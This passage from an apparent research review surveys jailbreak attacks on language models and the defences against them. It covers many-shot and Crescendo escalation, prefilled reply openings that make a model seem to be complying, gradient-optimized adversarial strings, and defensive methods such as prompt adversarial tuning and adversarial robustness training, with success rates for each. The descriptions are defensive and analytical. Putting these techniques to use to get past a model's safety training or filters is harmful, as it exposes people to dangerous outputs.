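Refusals in the prompt can also backfire. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) is by Yanshu Wang, Yang and colleagues, who are at Peking University but not in Yisen Wang's group. They combined demonstrations with two kinds of safety instruction. A role prompt told the model it was a safe and harmless assistant, and a task prompt told it its task was to give safe answers. They added three examples to each prompt, either harmless questions with answers or harmful requests with refusals. They then applied six well-known handwritten jailbreaks, none of which used harmful demonstrations.

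On AdvBench, example refusals raised the share of safe replies by an average of 2.2 percentage points with the role prompt and lowered it by 6.9 with the task prompt across the four models tested without a reasoning mode. For the older model Qwen-7B, the share rose from 94.6% to 99.1% with the role prompt and fell from 96.5% to 82.9% with the task prompt. For Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, where it works through a problem in writing before it answers, the share fell with both prompts, from 90.8% to 77.6% with the role prompt and from 77.4% to 61.5% with the task prompt.

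The contrast between the role prompt and the task prompt is weaker than the headline averages suggest. Yanshu Wang and colleagues exclude the reasoning mode from their average for the role prompt but include it in their average for the task prompt. With all five configurations in both averages, example refusals lower safety by 0.9 points under the role prompt and by 8.7 under the task prompt. Across all four of their benchmarks, the average loss is 0.9 points under the role prompt and 4.0 under the task prompt, and the effect varies between models and datasets by more than either amount.

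Their explanation is that examples reinforce a stated identity but draw attention away from a stated task, and that longer examples draw away more. The individual results don't follow that pattern closely. Under the task prompt, harmless examples helped Qwen3-8B and refusals hurt it, while harmless examples hurt Llama-2 and refusals made almost no difference. The experiment also used only one wording of each instruction, so the results could be due to those particular wordings.

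The remaining result is hard to reconcile with the mixture model, in which a refusal can only push towards safety. In a related finding, *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* reports that adding harmless examples of a helpful assistant among harmful ones reduced harmful compliance in some models and increased it in others. Developers therefore can't assume that safe-looking examples are safe to add, and have to test them on each model.

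### Newer models

Later models resist harmful demonstrations much better than the GPT-4 of 2023 did. In tests by Chen and colleagues, with no defense in place, the attack succeeded on about 10% of requests to GPT-4o and to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on both AdvBench and HarmBench. With 256 harmful examples, it succeeded on 10.7% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% of requests to DeepSeek-V3. Chen and colleagues used different examples and judging from Wei and colleagues, so the drop from 81% doesn't measure progress exactly, but those differences are unlikely to explain a drop this large.

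More examples don't always help the attacker either. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. With two of the three kinds of instruction they tried, models were vulnerable early on, became less so as the prompt grew, and then became more vulnerable again. From both the mixture theorem and the fine-tuning account, one would expect vulnerability to rise steadily, but that describes only part of what happens.

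The same newer models remained highly vulnerable to other attacks that work through the conversation. One of these, Crescendo, starts with innocent questions and escalates over several turns. Chen and colleagues found that on AdvBench it succeeded 100% of the time against GPT-4o and 88.9% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. On HarmBench, its success rate against GPT-4o was 46%. The single refusal at the end cut the rate to zero in each case. Developers seem to have reduced the weakness that Wei and colleagues found without removing the wider dependence on context behind it.

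In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models from thirteen families, released between 2023 and the end of 2025, with 56 jailbreak techniques. The most effective techniques were role-play, instructions that dictate how the reply must begin or forbid refusals, and gradient-based prompts. They do not name demonstrations among the leading techniques. Safety varied greatly between families, with OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models the safest, but size did not predict it. Further training often made models less safe. After DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model into Llama-3.1-70B by training it on the reasoning model's worked solutions, the success rate of one attack on AdvBench rose from 7.9% to 58.6%. This agrees with the finding of Yisen Wang's group that training for reasoning can suppress safety.

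The most effective attack that Xing Li and colleagues tested is closely related to harmful demonstrations. Some services let a customer write the opening words of the model's reply, and an attacker can use this to make the model appear to have already begun complying. The researchers found that these openings multiplied the average success rate by 3.4 in models answering without extended reasoning. In the mixture model, such an opening is the same kind of evidence as an earlier compliant reply, but it comes where recent text counts most.

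This attack affected commercial models very differently. On AdvBench, it raised the rate for Gemini 3 Pro from 1.54% to 75.77%, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 1.92% to 3.46% and GPT-5.2 stayed at 0.19%. The difference may come partly from how each service handles a reply that the customer has started, and not only from the model's training. Still, the low figures show that text imitating compliance does not always defeat a deployed system.

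### Filters around the model

All these experiments test the model alone or with additions to its prompt. Companies often add content filters, which check the user's message before the model reads it or the reply before the user sees it. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026), a study from CISPA, a German information security research centre, tested jailbreaks against the model and filters together. Nearly every technique was detected by at least one filter, and the researchers conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice.

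An input filter would probably recognise the in-context attack more easily than a single disguised question, because the attack's prompt contains ten or more harmful requests with compliant answers, all in plain language. The 81% for GPT-4 therefore measures the model's own refusals, and it would overstate the risk from a service that also screened its inputs.

Detection by at least one filter is a generous standard, though. A company that runs a single filter catches only the attacks that filter detects, and one that runs several will also block more innocent messages. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* reports that filters still need a better balance between catching attacks and letting ordinary users' messages through. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also leave the filters out, as with defences added to the prompt.

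## Optimized prompts, the comparison with image models, and robust alignment

Optimized prompts are the jailbreaks that most resemble the adversarial examples used against image models. In both cases, an attacker uses the model's gradients to search for an input that makes a wrong output more likely. For a language model, that output is usually a reply that begins by agreeing to the request.

The search is much harder with text than with images. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can adjust all of them slightly at once. A prompt is made of discrete tokens, and the gradient only indicates which substitutions might work, so the search has to test them. The image attacks described earlier finish in 10 or 20 steps. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), Meade, Patel and Reddy let each search run for up to 24 hours, or about 1,730 steps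 on average. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, two of three searches still found no string that worked.

Optimized strings transfer between language models less reliably than researchers first thought, which weakens the resemblance to image models. In 2023 Zou and colleagues reported that strings optimized on small open models also worked on others, including commercial ones. Meade and colleagues tried such strings on 13 open models and counted how many extra harmful replies each string produced. Some transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Koala-7B, but the average increase was close to zero on all six models trained for safety on human preferences. Strings didn't even transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2. Meade and colleagues reproduced the earlier results on the original models, so the disagreement comes from their wider choice of targets. Mo and colleagues found the same unevenness in commercial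 models, where strings made on Vicuna models succeeded 92% of the time against GPT-3.5 and 5% against GPT-4.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The limit on pixel changes in image tests ensures that the picture still shows the same object, so a changed answer is always a mistake. Jailbreaks have no such limit, so an attacker can openly add a page of role-play or fifty example conversations.

This causes two problems for applying the image defences to language models. Adversarial training searches a fixed set for the worst input, and researchers haven't agreed on the corresponding set of prompts. Rewording a prompt can also change what the user is asking for, so a different reply may be right. For example, asking for a poisoning scene in a novel is different from asking for instructions for making the poison.

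The comparison with image models fits the in-context attack, the group's best-known, less well than it fits any optimized string. Nobody wants a classifier to react to invisible noise, but users do want a language model to follow the examples they give it. Removing all sensitivity to examples would also remove in-context learning. The model has to learn for which requests examples should not change its answer, which takes judgement more than perception.

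### Adversarial training moved into a prefix

Mo and colleagues call their method Prompt Adversarial Tuning. It keeps the alternation of adversarial training but leaves the model's weights alone. The only things that change are two short strings, an attack string $a$ of 20 tokens after the user's request and a defence prefix $d$ of 15 tokens before it. In each round, the method first improves the attack and then the defence:

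$$a^\star = \arg\min_a\ \mathcal{L}(y_{\text{comply}} \mid d, x, a)$$

$$d^\star = \arg\min_d\ \big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(y_{\text{help}} \mid d, x') + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid d, x, a)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $x'$ a harmless one, and $\mathcal{L}$ the negative log-probability of the reply named first. The attack string makes compliance more likely, and the prefix makes refusal more likely despite the attack while keeping the normal answer to harmless questions likely. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the prefix's two aims. Training used 25 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 ordinary questions that people typed into a search engine.

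Mo and colleagues describe this as a min-min optimization because each side minimises its own loss. In image training, the attacker maximises the same loss that the model minimises. The difference matters somewhat, because a string that makes compliance likely will usually make refusal unlikely, but it may not be the string that makes refusal least likely. The method also trains against one attack string shared by all 25 requests, whereas image training finds the worst version of each picture. The prefix is therefore trained against a weaker attack than a robust image classifier is.

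The prefix worked very well against attackers who didn't know about it. Averaged over five attacks, including the in-context attack, it cut the success rate on AdvBench from 70.8% to 1.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama-2-7B. The Vicuna result is more informative because a plain written reminder to be safe already cut Llama-2's rate to 1.4%. The best competing defence on Vicuna, which shifts the model's token probabilities towards safe replies, cut the rate to 4.2%.

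Mo and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and the defence. They ran this adaptive test with four of the five attacks.

| Attack | Vicuna, no defence | Vicuna, prefix | Vicuna, prefix known | Llama-2, no defence | Llama-2, prefix | Llama-2, prefix known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 92% | 1% | 23% | 36% | 0% | 12% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 5% | 37% | 20% | 2% | 9% |
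| PAIR | 79% | 1% | 21% | 60% | 1% | 15% |
| TAP | 55% | 2% | 18% | 47% | 1% | 13% |

On Vicuna, the attack success rate rose again to between 18% and 37%. The prefix still stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but no longer nearly all of them. Defences against image attacks have long had the same problem. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that adaptive attacks could defeat most of the published language-model defences they examined.

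The trade-off between robustness and usefulness seen in image models also appears in language models. A smaller $\alpha$ blocked more attacks but lowered Vicuna's score on a test of general knowledge, which Mo and colleagues liken to the trade-off in adversarial training. Any loss of usefulness was small at the chosen setting. Vicuna's conversation score rose from 6.55 to 6.68, while GPT-4's fell from 9.32 to 8.77.

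The prefix transferred between models more reliably than attack strings do. A prefix made on Llama-3-8B cut the gradient search's success rate on Vicuna from 92% to 2%. A possible reason is that a prefix only has to trigger refusals the target model has already learned, while an attack string has to overcome them.

### Choosing among replies by the model's internal states

In *Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking*, the model writes several replies and a small second network, with fewer than 5 million parameters, picks the safest. This ranker uses the model's internal activations for the request and for each reply, taken from about a quarter of the way through the model's layers, to score how well each reply matches the request. It is trained to score safe replies higher.

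Given one safe and one harmful reply to the same request, the ranker picked the safe one about 88% of the time on HarmBench and on SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, and 90% of the time on JailbreakBench. These are averages over three models of about 7 billion parameters. A pretrained GPT-2, used as a judge for comparison, scored 45%, 55% and 62%. Beating GPT-2 shows very little, since guessing would score 50%.

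The labels are a bigger problem. The researchers produced the replies with the in-context attack and the in-context defence, then labelled them by keyword. Replies with words such as "Sorry" or "unable" counted as safe, and those with "sure" or "certainly" as harmful. A simple word search would therefore have done at least as well as the ranker on this test. The ranker may have learned what a refusal looks like inside the model rather than what makes a reply harmful. Its result on a test of social bias is consistent with this, since accuracy dropped to 52.5% when the better answer was not marked by a refusal.

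In a fairer test, the ranker chose among replies that two of the models actually wrote. Compared with taking the model's most probable reply, this raised the average rate of safe choices from 68% to 73% on HarmBench, from 65% to 77% on SorryBench, and from 25% to 39% on JailbreakBench. Accuracy on competition mathematics stayed at about 69%. The method takes little compute and does little harm to performance, but it can't help when every candidate reply is harmful. The experiments also didn't test the ranker against attackers who try to fool it.

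The same paper says that current alignment techniques "tend to be superficial and inadequate". This claim rests on a citation of Xiangyu Qi and colleagues' *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which argued that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. That would explain why attacks that supply the opening words of the reply work so well. The ranking experiments don't test this idea, and the proposed remedy doesn't change the superficial training.

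### Does preference training already make models robust?

These defences don't change how a developer trains the model, and the group dismissed adversarial training of language models as impractical in its 2023 paper. The case for building robustness into alignment training has to come mostly from other researchers.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary training can already make models much more robust to optimized prompts. Meade and colleagues compared models trained on human preferences with models that had only learned to imitate good replies. Both kinds refused most direct harmful requests. Strings optimized through 100 steps of gradient search produced no extra harmful replies from the preference-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B, but they raised the share of harmful replies from the imitation-trained models by at least 40 percentage points. One of the imitation-trained models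 had learned from Llama-2-7B-Chat's own replies to refuse direct requests, but it did not become robust to the strings.

The one controlled comparison doesn't support crediting preference training itself for the resistance. Meade and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data both ways, and the two versions were about equally easy to break. They suspect that the model was too small or the data too limited. The larger preference-trained models also had other advantages, including extensive testing by human attackers in several cases. Resistance to optimized strings is also only part of robustness. In Mo and colleagues' tests on undefended Llama-2-7B, the gradient search succeeded 36% of the time and PAIR's reworded requests succeeded 60% of the time.

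Preference training can make a model easier to attack. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, trained four open models on 251,334 human judgements of everyday actions. They trained one version of each model to prefer the correct moral verdict over a wrong one, using a standard method called direct preference optimization. This improved the models' moral judgement but made them more vulnerable to attacks. On HarmBench, the attack success rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 26% to 38%. They trained another version without preferred replies, adjusting its internal representations so that actions people judge alike ended up close together. With this training, Qwen3-8B's rate fell to 15%. The changes in attack success rate went in the same direction in all four models.

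This doesn't contradict Meade and colleagues, because learning to label actions as right or wrong is different from learning to refuse. But it does show that preference training adds no robustness by itself. A control run with shuffled labels produced almost half of the improvement from reshaping the representations on Qwen3-14B, though only a fifth on Qwen3-8B, so some of the benefit had little to do with human moral categories.

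### Training for robustness

An image defender knows what must stay constant, namely the answer for every picture within the pixel limit. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, propose intent as the equivalent for language. (The first author is Yixu Wang, but Xingjun Ma, a co-author of Yisen Wang's 2019 image paper, is also on this one.) A model should treat a request the same way however the user words it. The difficulty is that a program can check a multiple-choice answer reliably, while free-form replies need a fallible judge. If training simply penalises differences between the two, a model can satisfy it by getting worse at the multiple-choice version. Wang and colleagues therefore add the penalty

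$$\sum_{c \ne a}\big(R_c - \mathrm{sg}[R_a]\big)^2$$

where $R_c$ is the model's average error on wording $c$, $R_a$ is its error on the checkable version, and $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats that value as fixed. Only the free-form behaviour can move to close the gap.

On safety questions built differently from the training set, the share of cases in which a 14-billion-parameter model handled every wording correctly rose from 14% to 61%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 26%, though it was right on 85% of the individual prompts. The measure is strict, because a model that is right 85% of the time on unrelated questions would get ten in a row right only about 20% of the time. It is still relevant to attacks, because an attacker needs only one wording that works.

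*RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of in-context alignment to models that reason in writing before they answer. Yisen Wang is not an author, but the first author, Zeming Wei, also led the 2023 paper, and the argument builds on the self-correction theory that Wang co-wrote. The paper treats the model's own safety reasoning as context that steers the final reply. In a simplified model where an attacker wraps a harmful goal in $k$ harmless ideas, the safety reasoning needed for a refusal grows at least in proportion to $k$. The training method, Risk-Aware Preference Optimization, therefore rewards more safety reasoning for more complicated prompts. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, it cut the attack success rate for Qwen3-8B from 62% to 7%. PAIR and TAP still succeeded 17% and 19% of the time against the 1.7-billion-parameter version, but an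 equally small model wrote those attacks, and a stronger attacker would probably do better.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) presents the method closest to adversarial training. One language model learns to disguise harmful requests while another learns to refuse them, and the two take turns improving. A theorem guarantees that the second model is safe at the equilibrium of this game, but it assumes that the model already gives the best possible reply to every prompt. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that finding this equilibrium exactly is generally intractable.

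In their results on Qwen2.5-7B, such training made gradient-optimized strings, the attack most like an adversarial image, ineffective but left more conversational attacks largely intact. The trained model complied with 13% of plain HarmBench requests and with 11% when the attacker added an optimized string. AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of persuasion strategies in ordinary language, still succeeded 55% of the time. The success rate of X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, fell only from 95% to 85%.

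The main benefit of training the defender against an attacker was that it learned when not to refuse. When Wen and colleagues trained the defender without an attacker, on plain harmful requests, disguised requests succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 20% for the full method. But that model answered only half of the harmless requests that looked suspicious, while the full method's model answered 97%.

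The strongest results so far come from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*. Their system attacks a model in several ways, tries different training recipes on the successful attacks, and keeps the best new version only if it still follows instructions and answers harmless questions about as well as the original. It then repeats the process with the new version. After one to three rounds, the average success rate of X-Teaming, an attack not used in training, fell from 86% to 31% across four models. X-Teaming succeeded 57% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna, the most resistant of the four leading commercial and open models used for comparison.

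The training's side effects varied. Two of the four models answered more harmless questions that sound dangerous, and two answered slightly fewer. Ministral-3-14B scored five percentage points lower on a test of graduate-level science. Zheng and colleagues trained small add-on sets of weights instead of whole networks, on models of up to 27 billion parameters and larger ones that use only part of their network at a time. The 2023 objection that such training is impractical is therefore much weaker. It is less clear whether the training is effective enough, since X-Teaming, which adapts to a model's replies but does not use its weights, still succeeded 17% of the time against the most resistant of the four models.
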